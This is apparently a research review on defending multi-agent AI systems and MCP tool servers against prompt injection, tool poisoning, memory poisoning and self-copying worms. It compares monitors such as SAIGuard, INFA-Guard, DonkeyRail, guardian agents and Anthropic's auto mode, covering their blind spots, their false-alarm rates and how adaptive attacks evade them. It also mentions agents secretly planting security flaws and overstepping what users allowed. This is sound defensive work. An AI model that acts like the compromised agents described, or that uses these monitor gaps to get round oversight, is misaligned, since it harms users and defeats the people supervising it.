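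*Detecting Threats in Multi-Agent Orchestration Systems* (Ben Naim, 2026) argues that adding more sensors of this kind only produces more separate views of the same attack. The article proposes checking each handoff between two agents against its own normal pattern: what a request usually contains, how often it occurs and what the receiving agent does afterwards. A request for passport details that didn't follow a booking would then stand out. Ben Naim works for ARMO, which sells security monitoring, and the article gives no measurements.

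Approval screens can have the same gap. Each screen may show one agent's tools while none shows the full sequence across agents, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a list of threats drafted partly with generative AI.

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which the researchers attacked one of six agents through a tool and compared the group's internal records with those from a normal run. No agent's record differed by more than 3%, but the combined record differed by 51.78%. The second figure depends heavily on how the researchers combined the records, since joining the six end to end could not have given a difference above 3%. The experiment illustrates the argument, but it doesn't measure how much attacks grow in general.

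### Labelling where a message came from

The simplest label names the agent that sent a message, so the next model can tell that agent's words from the user's. Lee and Tiwari found that this label does little alone but is much more effective when combined with other defences. When they also repeated the user's instructions around earlier agents' responses, the attack's success rate fell to 16%.

In the hotel example, the label on the request for passport details would accurately name the research agent, but it wouldn't show that the idea came from a web page. A monitor needs a label that shows where information originated.

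*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes such a record. Each step lists the agent, its role, its action and the result, with links to the items used in that step. A link might record that a tool returned a certain result, or that one item derives from another. An investigator could follow the links from the email to the passport request and then to the hotel's page.

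Deciding which links to record is difficult because a framework can log all the text in a model's context but can't directly observe which part led to a given message. If it links each message to everything in the context, almost every message from a research agent will appear to derive from some untrusted page. Linking only the likely causes may leave out the actual one. Paduraru and colleagues have not yet published test results for their framework.

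### Detecting text that copies itself

A monitor can detect a self-copying attack without a history of earlier activity. The email worm built by Cohen and colleagues spreads only if the model reproduces the hostile text, so the model's output has to resemble part of its input. Their detector, Virtual Donkey, compares the two and blocks the output if they look suspiciously similar. It caught every worm in the tests and flagged 1.5% of harmless outputs. It also remained effective against wording it had not seen before and on a different collection of emails.

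In the later version of the study, Cohen and colleagues call the detector DonkeyRail and report a false-positive rate of 1.7%, with a delay of 7.6 to 38.3 milliseconds. At that rate, an assistant that drafts 100 harmless emails a day would trigger about two false alarms daily. Some would probably come from replies that quote earlier messages, since quoting is also a form of copying.

The detector is well suited to catching worms but of little use against other kinds of corruption. In the hotel example, the research agent passes on a request in its own words, so there is no copied text for the detector to find.

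### Asking a model to judge each message

A language model can judge what a sender is requesting, however they word the message. The monitor holds the message, gives it to the model with instructions about what counts as unsafe, and then delivers, edits or blocks it based on the model's answer.

What a judge can detect depends heavily on how much of the history it sees. It has little reason to object to the request to email six passport numbers to a hotel if it sees only that request. If it also sees the employee's question and the earlier messages, it can notice that nobody asked for a booking. A *guardian agent* is a monitor built from a language model that keeps this history for each agent it watches. However, the history also exposes the judge to more of the attacker's text, which could mislead it.

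Zhou and colleagues tested two existing methods of this type when they evaluated INFA-Guard. Inspector is an independent reviewer that corrects messages between agents, while Challenger has the agents question one another's answers. In one test, hostile agents tried to persuade the others to give wrong answers to common-sense questions. When the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, Inspector reduced the share giving wrong answers from 59.3% to 26.9%. When they ran on Qwen3-235B, a larger open model, the share fell only from 79.3% to 76.3%. The guard model was GPT-4o in both cases, so a judge's results with one set of agents may not carry over to another.

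Challenger made things worse in some tests. When attackers poisoned the memory of Qwen3 agents, 44.0% of the agents went wrong with no defence and 54.3% with Challenger. This may be because more discussion gives misled agents more chances to persuade the rest.

### Learning what normal communication looks like

SAIGuard, a detector by Shi and colleagues, checks messages before they are delivered. It learns from harmless conversations and looks for messages that would push the group of agents away from that kind of conversation.

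SAIGuard represents the group as a graph, with a point for each agent and a line for each channel between agents. An embedding model turns the text describing each agent's role, memory, tools and past messages into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. When a message arrives, SAIGuard adds the message's numbers to the recipient's list and zeros to every other agent's list.

The simulation then uses a *graph neural network*, a model that processes information along the lines of a graph, to update each agent's numbers based on those of its neighbours. Each update represents one round of conversation, and the experiments simulated two rounds. No agent runs during the simulation, so it estimates how far the message's influence might reach but doesn't predict what any agent would write.

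A second network, the decoder, then tries to reconstruct the simulated numbers. Because it has trained only on harmless conversations, it should do well on familiar states and badly on unfamiliar ones. If *x* is an agent's simulated state and *x̂* is the reconstruction, the error is the squared distance between them:

*e* = ‖*x̂* − *x*‖²

SAIGuard calculates this error for each agent and for a summary of the whole group, and it flags the message if any error is above its threshold.

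The thresholds come from the errors on harmless training conversations. SAIGuard finds the median error, then measures how far each error lies from it and takes the median of those distances, called the *median absolute deviation* or MAD:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when errors follow a bell curve. Suppose five harmless conversations have errors of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4. The median is 1.0 and the MAD is 0.1, so the threshold is about 1.44. Medians are useful here because a few odd conversations in the training data barely move them.

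But the decoder was trained on these conversations, so its errors on new harmless ones will tend to be larger. False alarms also become more likely as the group grows. If errors were independent and followed a bell curve, a harmless message would cross at least one threshold about 1.2% of the time with eight agents and 10% with 80. Real errors don't meet either condition, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

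When several messages arrive together, SAIGuard locates the source by first checking whether anything is above a threshold. If so, it flags each message whose recipient has an error above the agent threshold. It blocks hostile messages from outside the group. If someone has altered a message between two honest agents, SAIGuard deletes it and asks the sender to write it again, which keeps both agents working.

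If only the whole group's error is too high, SAIGuard raises an alarm but has no individual message to single out, and its published algorithm delivers all the messages. This is a gap because the method was meant to address cases where each agent looks normal but the group does not.

The main tests used eight GPT-4o-mini agents in four different arrangements, with three attacks per run. Shi and colleagues compared SAIGuard with six methods that look for abnormal agents after they have responded. Three (G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard) were designed for groups of language-model agents, and the other three (Dominant, PREM and TAM) are general methods for finding anomalies in graphs. XG-Guard had the best average of the six.

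| Attack | Success with no defence | With XG-Guard | With SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts | 19.26% | 9.06% | 8.49% |
| Attacks through tools | 54.06% | 17.51% | 9.62% |
| Poisoned memory | 51.16% | 38.99% | 3.36% |
| Altered messages between agents | 13.99% | 0.46% | 0.00% |
| Average | 34.62% | 16.51% | 5.37% |

About 80% of SAIGuard's advantage over XG-Guard comes from the memory attacks. SAIGuard also had the lowest attack success rates in groups of 20, 50 and 80 agents, and it did better than the main alternatives when the agents ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models.

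SAIGuard's results are less impressive than they look. In the experiments, it replaced the malicious prompts it detected with harmless ones, which a company under attack wouldn't have ready. The simulation also seems to contribute less than the paper's emphasis on it implies. On the memory attacks, removing the simulation lowered a detection score that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms only from 98.68% to 95.95%.

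On those same attacks, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of the hostile messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were hostile. If three in eight messages were hostile, as the set-up suggests, the false-positive rate was about 1%. At that false-positive rate, if one message in 1,000 were hostile, only about one flag in eleven would be correct.

### When new work looks like an attack

A detector trained only on harmless conversations learns what is familiar, not what an attack is, so it can mistake unfamiliar work for an attack. The travel team might start booking conferences, add an agent that handles visas, or switch to a model that writes longer messages. Any of these could produce states that the decoder reconstructs badly, even without an attack.

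The monitor can also miss an attack. The travel agents often send passport numbers to hotels, so the decoder may easily reconstruct a theft that takes the same form. And if the training conversations contain an attack that nobody noticed, the decoder may learn to treat it as normal.

Shi and colleagues varied the attacks, the models and the arrangement of the agents, but they did not report a false-alarm rate for harmless work of a kind missing from the training data. A company would need that rate before letting SAIGuard block messages automatically. It could retrain the detector after each change, but would first have to make sure the new conversations were harmless. It could also raise the threshold slightly, since performance in the tests was stable with multipliers from 2 to 4.

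### Separating attackers from the agents they infect

Zhou and colleagues' INFA-Guard also analyses a graph of agents, but it learns from conversations in which the researchers labelled the attackers and the agents those attackers infected.

An infected agent is uncorrupted at first, so changes in its replies over time reveal the infection. INFA-Guard uses each agent's latest reply, the difference from its previous reply, and the average of all its replies so far. A graph neural network combines these with the messages between agents to estimate the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. Different parts of the network handle early and late rounds because the signs of infection change as a conversation goes on.

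INFA-Guard also assumes that an infection must have come from a neighbour. During training, it adds a penalty for each agent that seems infected when no neighbour looks suspicious:

penalty = *P* × (1 − *A*)² × (1 − *I*)²

Here *P* is the agent's infection score, *A* is the highest attack score among its neighbours and *I* is their highest infection score. If *P* is 0.8 and both *A* and *I* are 0.1, the penalty is 0.52. If one neighbour's attack score is 0.9 instead, the penalty drops to about 0.006.

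The same assumption helps locate the source. When an agent seems infected but none of its neighbours has been flagged, INFA-Guard checks how far the agent is from known attackers and whether its infection score is rising. If the agent is more than two steps away and its score is steady, INFA-Guard treats the result as a false alarm. Otherwise, it marks the most suspicious neighbour as the missed source.

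Shared files and memory can violate this assumption. If two agents that never talk to each other read the same poisoned file, INFA-Guard may miss both or flag an uncorrupted neighbour. The graph would need to include the file as well as the agents.

In its repair step, INFA-Guard replaces an attacking agent with a copy of the agent that has the lowest attack score, including its model, role, memory and tools. An infected agent stays in place, but a language model rewrites its reply to remove harmful or misleading content. Sound messages from the other agents are then meant to bring it back to normal.

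Replacing a compromised agent works when agents are interchangeable, as they largely are when they all answer the same question. A company can't replace a compromised payments agent with a copy of the agent that summarises documents. Rewriting an infected agent's reply doesn't delete hostile text that the agent has stored.

Zhou and colleagues compared INFA-Guard with G-Safeguard, Inspector, Challenger, AgentSafe and two versions of AgentXposed. AgentSafe restricts which agents can see sensitive information and checks their identities. AgentXposed questions agents to uncover hidden intentions, then redirects or removes suspects. The table gives the share of agents that behaved maliciously or wrongly after three rounds, for three of the five tests.

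| Attack | Agents' model | No defence | Best alternative | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | GPT-4o-mini | 59.3% | 26.9% (Inspector) | 23.3% |
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | Qwen3-235B | 79.3% | 26.3% (G-Safeguard) | 13.4% |
| Attacks through tools | GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | 12.0% (AgentSafe) | 2.1% |
| Attacks through tools | Qwen3-235B | 14.3% | 0.3% (AgentSafe) | 3.7% |
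| Poisoned memory | GPT-4o-mini | 38.3% | 18.0% (G-Safeguard) | 6.1% |
| Poisoned memory | Qwen3-235B | 44.0% | 13.3% (G-Safeguard) | 8.7% |

AgentSafe did better than INFA-Guard against tool attacks on Qwen3, although the paper says INFA-Guard had the lowest rate in every scenario. INFA-Guard only matched G-Safeguard on mathematics problems. Without retraining, INFA-Guard reduced the final rate from 20.9% to 9.1% in groups of 20 agents and from 17.3% to 9.2% in groups of 50.

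Part of the improvement on quiz questions may come from the guard model's ability to answer them, rather than from detection. Its instructions for rewriting a reply include giving the correct answer, and the guard was GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini. The tool attacks are more relevant here than the quizzes because they are designed to make agents follow hidden instructions or call a tool the attacker chose.

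INFA-Guard needs labelled attacks for training and at least one round of conversation before it can identify a corrupt agent. If an agent sends the passport numbers in the first round, the repair comes too late.

### Checking the trace against written rules

A rule-based monitor uses rules, written in advance, about what must or must not happen, so it doesn't need to learn what is normal. Paduraru and colleagues give templates for such rules, including one that requires a verification step shortly before any outside call that changes something. If an agent breaks a rule, the monitor can identify the first step that broke it and the agent responsible.

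*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents a working system of this type, AgenticRV, and tests it on software that responds to technical incidents. One rule allows a repair only if someone approved it within the last six recorded steps and a checkpoint was saved within the last three. The approval must come from a trusted check, not from a model's statement that someone approved the repair.

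A second monitor inspected each outgoing report's destination and contents. In a scripted test with 34 actions, six of them unsafe, each monitor alone let two unsafe actions through. Together they blocked all six and none of the 28 safe ones. Ferrando chose the actions and rules to test whether the monitors could work together, so the result isn't an estimate of how many real attacks they would stop.

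Another experiment tested what happens when a monitor receives only part of the record. The rule required an approval for the particular incident being reported. The approval took place in the orchestration framework, while the report went out through an MCP tool.

| What the approval monitor received | Unsafe reports sent, out of 6 | Safe reports blocked, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events from the framework and MCP, linked by incident | 0 | 0 |
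| The same events without the incident links | 1 | 0 |
| MCP events only, linked by incident | 0 | 2 |

With only MCP traffic, the monitor never received the approvals, so it blocked every legitimate report. Without the incident links, it accepted an approval for one incident as permission to report on another. More generally, Ferrando proves that no monitor can be right about two histories that look identical to it but require different answers.

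Removing events that seem irrelevant can change what a rule means. The six-step limit counts only the events the monitor receives, so filtering some out makes an old approval look recent.

Rules work better than a learned detector when agents take on new tasks, because an unfamiliar action is allowed unless it breaks a rule. But someone has to anticipate the harm. A rule that passport numbers may be sent only as part of a booking would stop the hotel theft, provided the monitor could recognise passport numbers and had a trusted record of the booking. A rule that only required hotels to be on an approved list might not stop it.

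### What an outside vendor could see

Ben Naim notes that agent frameworks already log handoffs. CrewAI logs which agent receives each task, LangGraph logs each move from one step to the next, and AutoGen logs which agent speaks. These logs usually go to developers' debugging tools, not to the security team. Some handoffs happen entirely inside one program, where kernel and network sensors can't detect them.

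| Method | What it needs | Could an outside vendor get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and links to sources | The sender of each message and the material behind it | Only if the customer's framework records and exports them |
| A model that judges messages | The message, and preferably the user's request and earlier messages | Yes for messages that pass through its gateway; the history needs a connection to the framework |
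| DonkeyRail | The input and output of each model call | Yes, if model calls pass through the vendor's proxy |
| SAIGuard | Every agent's role, memory, tools and messages, the graph, and the power to hold a message | Only through deep integration with the framework |
| INFA-Guard | Every reply and message, the graph, and labelled attacks for training | Detection could use exported logs; repair needs control of the agents |
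| Written rules | The events each rule mentions, with identifiers that link them | Yes, if the customer exports all of them |

To block a message, a vendor also needs the framework to wait for the vendor's answer before delivering it. Even full access to the customer's framework doesn't give the vendor the history of a supplier's agent that the customer's agents contact over A2A.

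## How well do monitors perform in direct comparison, and what do they cost?

In *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the most direct comparison so far, a monitor that judged each action cut a compromised agent's success rate from 72% to 12%, but wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. *ORBIT* tested four defences on one platform that let researchers change the attack, the defence or the connections between agents while keeping everything else the same. Most earlier studies tested one defence against one kind of attack in a purpose-built setting, so their results are hard to rank.

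### The coding test

In the main test, several agents worked at once in a shared copy of a real open-source project's code, each fixing a different reported fault. In the attacked runs, one agent had a system prompt with instructions to fix its fault properly and also secretly add a security flaw. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, and the monitors ran on GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model. Each defence was tested on the same 50 tasks.

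Another language model judged from the logs whether each attack had succeeded. In a sample of 100 cases from across the platform's tests, it agreed with a person 91% of the time. It agreed with a second model 92.5% of the time, and with itself on a second reading 95.4% of the time. Only one person graded the cases, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed. Errors on this scale could explain a gap of a few points between two defences, but not a drop of 60 points.

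The agent in this test is corrupt from the start, so the results show how well a defence limits the damage, but not whether it would detect a poisoned tool corrupting an agent. The platform also supports planted instructions, but the published comparison doesn't include them.

### Four defences against one compromised agent

| Defence | Attack success rate | 95% interval | Faults fixed in harmless runs |
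|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 58.3–82.5% | 55.5% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 64% | 50.1–75.9% | 62.5% |
| Dual-model design | 48% | 34.8–61.5% | 46.5% |
| Action monitor | 12% | 5.6–23.8% | 52.0% |
| Guardian agent | 12% | 5.6–23.8% | 57.5% |

The action monitor did as well as the guardian agent without the history that the guardian agent has, probably because an edit that adds a security flaw often looks suspicious on its own. Each reduced the success rate by 60 points (interval 46 to 74), which is a large effect even at the low end. This reduction came from a monitor far weaker than the agent it was checking.

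Warning agents that other agents might be compromised made little or no difference. The warning doesn't help when the compromised agent's instructions are in its own prompt.

The *dual-model design* divides an agent's work between two models. One uses the tools but never receives the raw text they return. The other reads that text but has no tools, so the worst a hidden instruction can make it do is write a misleading summary. It passes the facts to the first model, with a warning if the text contains instructions. In the weather example, the model with access to the calendar would receive the forecast and a note that the page also contained a command.

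This test was a poor match for that design, which filters only what comes from outside, because the hostile instructions were in the agent's own prompt. The drop from 72% to 48% is still probably real, since the reduction is between about 5 and 43 points if the two sets of runs are treated as independent. It may have happened because summaries left the agent with too little detail to do either of its jobs well. The design might work much better against poisoned tools, but this version covers tool results and not tool descriptions, so the description in the calculator attack would have gone straight to the model that holds the tools.

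None of the four defences measurably reduced the harm when agents acted together. A company therefore has to test a monitor against each threat the supplier claims it covers.

The platform's other tests gave similar results. When users asked agents running on Qwen3-235B to do harmful things in a web browser, the system-prompt warning cut the success rate from 36% to 7%, about as much as the other three defences did. When users asked GPT-4o agents to write malware, the warning, the action monitor and the guardian agent each cut the rate from 11.2% to zero. The dual-model design cut it only to 8.8%, because it cleans up tool results and the harmful requests came from the user.

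### The effect of a coordinator

A single Qwen3-235B agent carried out 17% of the harmful browser requests. When a central coordinator divided the work among several Qwen agents, the rate rose to 36%, an increase of 19 points (interval 7 to 31).

Other models didn't show the same effect. GPT-5.4 stayed at 3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0% to 5%, which could be chance. The attacker was the user, as in the group's earlier study of how agents are arranged, so the figures don't measure whether a coordinator makes it easier for a compromised agent to corrupt others. The doubled risk may therefore not apply to other models or other threats.

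### False blocks and the choice of threshold

Both monitors give each action a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and block it if the score reaches a threshold, normally 0.5. At that threshold, the action monitor wrongly blocked 27 actions across 14 of the 50 harmless tasks. The agents usually recovered by trying another approach, and every run finished. The share of faults fixed was 3.5 percentage points lower than without a monitor, a difference that could be due to chance.

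Hagag and colleagues also tried higher thresholds, which block only the most suspicious actions.

| Threshold | Attack success, action monitor | Harmless actions blocked, action monitor | Attack success, guardian agent | Harmless actions blocked, guardian agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 27 | 12% | 31 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10 | 24% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3 | 32% | 4 |

At 0.9, the action monitor made only three false blocks, but 30% of attacks succeeded, compared with 12% at 0.5. The 0.9 setting still reduced attack success by 42 percentage points, compared with 60 at 0.5, although the researchers write that it gives up most of the security gain. The middle setting reduced attack success by 52 points, to 20%, and made far fewer false blocks than 0.5. The difference between 12% and 20% is only four runs.

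In this test the lowest threshold looks best, because an agent that was wrongly blocked had to do little more than try again. It would be less attractive in a payments system where every blocked action had to wait for a person to review it.

The 28% is a share of tasks, and the false-positive rate per action would be much lower. Anthropic reports that its automatic monitor for Claude Code, called auto mode, wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. If errors were independent, a task with *n* checked actions would have at least one false block with probability

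1 − (1 − 0.004)ⁿ

With 82 actions, this comes to 28%. A long task for several agents could easily involve that many, so a monitor that seems almost perfect per action can still interrupt more than a quarter of such tasks. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a similar rate per run from a replay of recorded runs from AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection. General monitoring rules flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs and caught 70.1% of the successful attacks.

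The dual-model design has a different drawback. It never blocks an action, but it reduced the share of faults fixed by 9.2 percentage points when the researchers compared the same tasks with and without it (interval 4.5 to 14.0). Summaries leave out details that a programmer needs. This drawback applies to every task, including the great majority that no one attacks.

### Delay and computing cost

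Hagag and colleagues spent about $41 (82 cents a run) on a typical batch of 50 coding runs with an action monitor. Nearly all of this went to model calls, including the agents' own, so the total doesn't show how much the monitor added.

In another of their tests, agents had a fixed time to divide up software tasks. Waiting for the monitor used so much of that time that the agents got only about 40% of their turns, and the researchers left those results out.

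How long a check takes depends heavily on whether it needs a large language model. In *NEXUS* (2026), a compact monitor took 0.2 milliseconds per decision, while GPT-4o took about 1,200. GPT-4o was more accurate, scoring 0.956 against 0.881 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. A small classifier in *AgentRedBench* (2026) scanned each tool result in about 39 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. It flagged none of 110 harmless results, which is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 2.7%. *StepGuard* (2026) reports 600 milliseconds per check for a model that reviews each step. Its checks took 2.5 seconds per task, or 7% of the total time.

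In all three cases, the developers measured their own monitor. Two other studies also timed competing monitors. In *MENTOR* (2026), with agents running on Llama 3.1, a monitor called DynaGuard added about 2.4 seconds to each tool call. Progent, which checks calls against written rules, added about 30 seconds, so a rule-based design isn't always fast. In *ExpGuard* (2026), a small classifier added 0.7 seconds to a whole task, while a language model that audited and rewrote text added 24 seconds and about 4,000 tokens. Each study was promoting its own new monitor, but differences this large are unlikely to come from bias alone.

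A monitor can save money by running an expensive check only when a cheap one flags something. Anthropic's monitor first answers yes or no in a single token, and reasons at length only about the calls it flags. Out of 10,000 harmless calls, about 850 would go to the slower stage, which would block 40. The two stages together miss more actions that should be blocked than the quick stage would alone, because the slower stage clears some calls that the quick one rightly flagged.

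Anthropic tested the two-stage monitor on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user allowed. The quick stage alone missed 6.6% of them, and the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full system could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases were mistakes by an overeager agent, so the test doesn't measure how often the monitor misses poisoned tools.

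Independent tests of gateways exist, but they don't cover the gateways' security checks. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven MCP gateways, mostly in their default settings. Four give the model every tool definition at once, and three let it search for the tools it needs.

| Average per gateway type, with GPT-5.4 | All definitions at once | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task, no irrelevant tools | 20.8 s | 30.1 s |
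| Time per task, 1,500 irrelevant tools | 64.1 s | 38.7 s |
| Tokens per turn, no irrelevant tools | 8,300 | 9,100 |
| Tokens per turn, 1,500 irrelevant tools | 233,300 | 12,600 |

For a company with many tools, the way its gateway presents them may therefore add more overhead than a fast security check would. The search design also kept some hostile text away from the model. With no irrelevant tools, attacks through tools and their surroundings succeeded 30.9% of the time under the search design, compared with 47.2% under the other design. Agents using the search design completed almost as many harmless tasks (85.1% against 87.2%). Each configuration ran only once, so small differences mean little.

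The study also shows why attack success rates should be reported with completion rates for harmless tasks. With the older GPT-5.1, agents using the Enkrypt gateway fell for only 11.3% of these attacks, but they completed just 23.3% of harmless tasks. The attacks rarely succeeded because the agents had trouble completing any task, whether it came from the user or the attacker.

### How many alerts a deployed monitor produces

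There are fewer public figures on alert volume than on delay. Anthropic says that at one customer, the software company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions included a block. At that rate, 500 sessions a day would include about 50 with a block, but few of these would need a person's attention, because the agent normally tries something else. Claude Code falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

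Anthropic presents the 10% block rate as evidence that the monitor is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the number alone can't show this because it includes both correct and false blocks. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a monitor built for production use, warns that a block rate is not a false-positive rate. To measure false positives, someone has to review and label a sample of decisions. We found no independent count of how many alerts a deployed monitor raises per day or how long staff spend on them.

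### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

The attacks in the coding test came from fixed templates, and Hagag and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the defences look better than they would against attackers who adapt. The platform also lets researchers tell a monitor which type of attack to expect. A company wouldn't normally know this, so any result that relied on it would be optimistic.

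*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences which stopped most fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the best existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the best new attack testers developed for this model worked 81% of the time. The model is more than two years old, so these rates don't describe current models, but the reason for the gap still applies.

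CAISI also tried five attack tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Independent attempts would have brought it close to 100%, so attacks on some tasks evidently kept failing despite the repetition. In the coding test, ten independent attempts at the 12% rate would succeed at least once 72% of the time, as often as a single attempt with no defence. The real figure would probably be lower, because a monitor that catches an attack once is likely to catch it again.

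Large competitions come closer to real conditions because many people invent and revise attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one with more than 400 participants and 250,000 attempts. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 leading models, but success rates varied widely between models.

A perfect score on fixed attacks may provide almost no evidence of how well a monitor works. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on. But even without a monitor, an average of only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the monitor had hardly anything to stop. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

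Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a more demanding test of the monitor. It showed Anthropic one set of successful attacks and kept another set secret. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, it caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The monitor therefore improved even on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, but the 7% doesn't measure how well it would perform against testers who adapted to the stronger version.

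## Who is responsible for stopping these attacks, and can an outside monitor take that on?

In practice, the company that deploys the agent is mainly responsible for stopping these attacks, because the makers of the software in between mostly leave the job to that company. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about such weaknesses to four organisations, and all four declined to treat them as flaws in their products. Official guidance on MCP is mostly recommendations. An outside monitoring company can do much of the monitoring, but it can't make the customer's model more resistant or check activity that isn't sent to it.

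### Five rejected reports

Shaikh and Montaruli filed their reports privately before publishing the study, which gives a software maker time to prepare a fix.

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of MCP's official software library (SDK) | Rug pulls | The protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls" |
| LangChain | Authenticity of data from a server | The library should pass on exactly what the server supplies and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation" |
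| LangChain | Tool arguments that skip the check against the tool's schema | The library is working as intended |
| Microsoft, for its AutoGen framework | Changes to a tool's schema | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted |
| deepset, for its Haystack framework | Tool poisoning | This is "trusted configuration behavior rather than a framework vulnerability" |

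In the quoted replies, no organisation denied that the attacks work. Each decided the behaviour was not a fault in its own product, and deepset agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that no part of the agent stack takes responsibility for stopping these attacks, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. The SDK maintainers said the defence belongs in the host application, yet none of the five reports went to a company that makes one, such as the maker of Cursor. None went to a model developer either, and model developers have taken on part of the job. Anthropic, for example, trains its models to resist planted instructions and publishes how often they fail.

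Shaikh and Montaruli point out that no model provider backs that effort with a service agreement covering resistance to injection, so a customer may have no remedy if the next version of a model does worse. Both work at Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software and benefits if customers decide that frameworks won't protect them. But the replies are consistent with their audit of the frameworks' code, which anyone can repeat.

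### Should a library pass text on unchanged?

LangChain has good reasons for its position. Its library had about 126 million downloads a month in May 2026, so a filter that rejected even a few per cent of harmless tools would break a lot of working software. If the library rewrote tool descriptions without telling users, the model would also receive text they had not approved.

However, a library can detect changes by pinning each description and alerting the application if it changes, while still passing the text on exactly as it arrived. LangChain's reply also doesn't specify who should do the validating. Shaikh and Montaruli interpret it as assigning the job to model developers, but the words they quote don't mention model developers.

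The rejection of the other LangChain report is easier to defend. Checking arguments against a schema does little to protect a user from a malicious server, because the server writes the schema. An attacker who wants invoices can declare a parameter for them.

### Can the host review every call?

MCP lets a server notify clients when its list of tools changes. The SDK maintainers are right that this can't stop a rug pull, since a malicious server can change a tool without sending the notification. The host is better placed to stop one because it receives the new definitions, dispatches the calls and can ask the user.

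Many hosts don't use that position, since most of the applications that Yao and colleagues examined have no approval step by default. Reviewing calls also doesn't show whether a tool's description has changed. In the MCP specification's example, a client may keep its copy of the tool list for five minutes. A client that refreshed on that schedule could receive a new description mid-task, so the host would have to compare the old and new tool definitions at every refresh.

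When a company builds its own agent with a library such as LangChain, the company's program is the host. By the SDK maintainers' answer, the company's own developers are therefore responsible for stopping these attacks, but they may not realise that the library leaves this to them.

### Is a configured server already trusted?

The argument for trusting a configured server is strongest when the server runs on the user's own computer. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that the SDK doesn't defend a client against a malicious server that the client starts, because that server can already run any code. Such a server could read the user's SSH keys directly, without misleading an agent.

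A remote server has no such power. The hostile weather server in the earlier example can reach the user's calendar only through the agent, so poisoned text gives it access that the user never granted. The same is true of a local server in a well-configured sandbox. "The attacker already controls the server" is therefore a much better answer for local servers than for remote ones.

Trust also depends on someone having decided to trust a server, and often nobody has. Servers can enter an agent's configuration through a file that colleagues share, so a developer may be running servers that someone else chose. The US National Security Agency warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that a connected server can often change its capabilities or its access to data without new approval. The agency also notes that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers.

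Microsoft's *MCP03*, a guide for users of its Azure cloud, gives a similar warning. In its example, a developer finds an open-source server on GitHub that summarises documents. The server's description contains a hidden instruction to send out email addresses from the documents. A developer who installed it would still meet AutoGen's assumption, which requires only that the developer configured the server.

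The guide advises customers, while the rejection judges whether AutoGen has a flaw, so the two don't strictly conflict. Together, they require the customer to make the assumption true by reviewing each server and each update. deepset likewise expects users to vet a tool server as they would any other outside service. But a review at installation covers less of the risk for a tool server, because its text can change what an agent does next, whereas conventional software handles a service's reply in a fixed way.

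### What the MCP specification makes binding

Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, from a draft of the July 2026 revision, puts most of the security requirements on servers. They must validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call their tools and sanitise outputs. It recommends, but does not require, that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling it and validate the results.

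This division makes sense when the server is honest and needs protection from bad requests, but it gives the binding duties to the attacker when the server is malicious. The July revision added another rule of this kind. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections, and the draft also forbids changing the list as a side effect of other requests. A server that changed its tools after a set number of calls would break that rule, but an attacker has no reason to follow it.

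The draft gives clients a few binding duties. They must distrust a server's labels for its tools, such as "read-only", unless they trust the server. Clients that connect over the web must also reject any tool whose definition contains a badly formed instruction for copying a parameter into a web request's header. The draft does not require clients to look for hostile instructions in a tool's description, or to reject them.

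The MCP specification sets binding security requirements for servers but has almost none for text on its way to the model. An individual's draft submitted to the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, goes too far in stating that the specification has no binding security requirements at all. Even the binding rules depend on developers choosing to follow them, since MCP's documentation acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce its security principles.

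The Model Context Protocol project has a security group working on how a client could verify a server's identity, including through signed statements. Verification would help against impersonators, but it wouldn't stop a properly identified supplier from publishing a hostile tool description.

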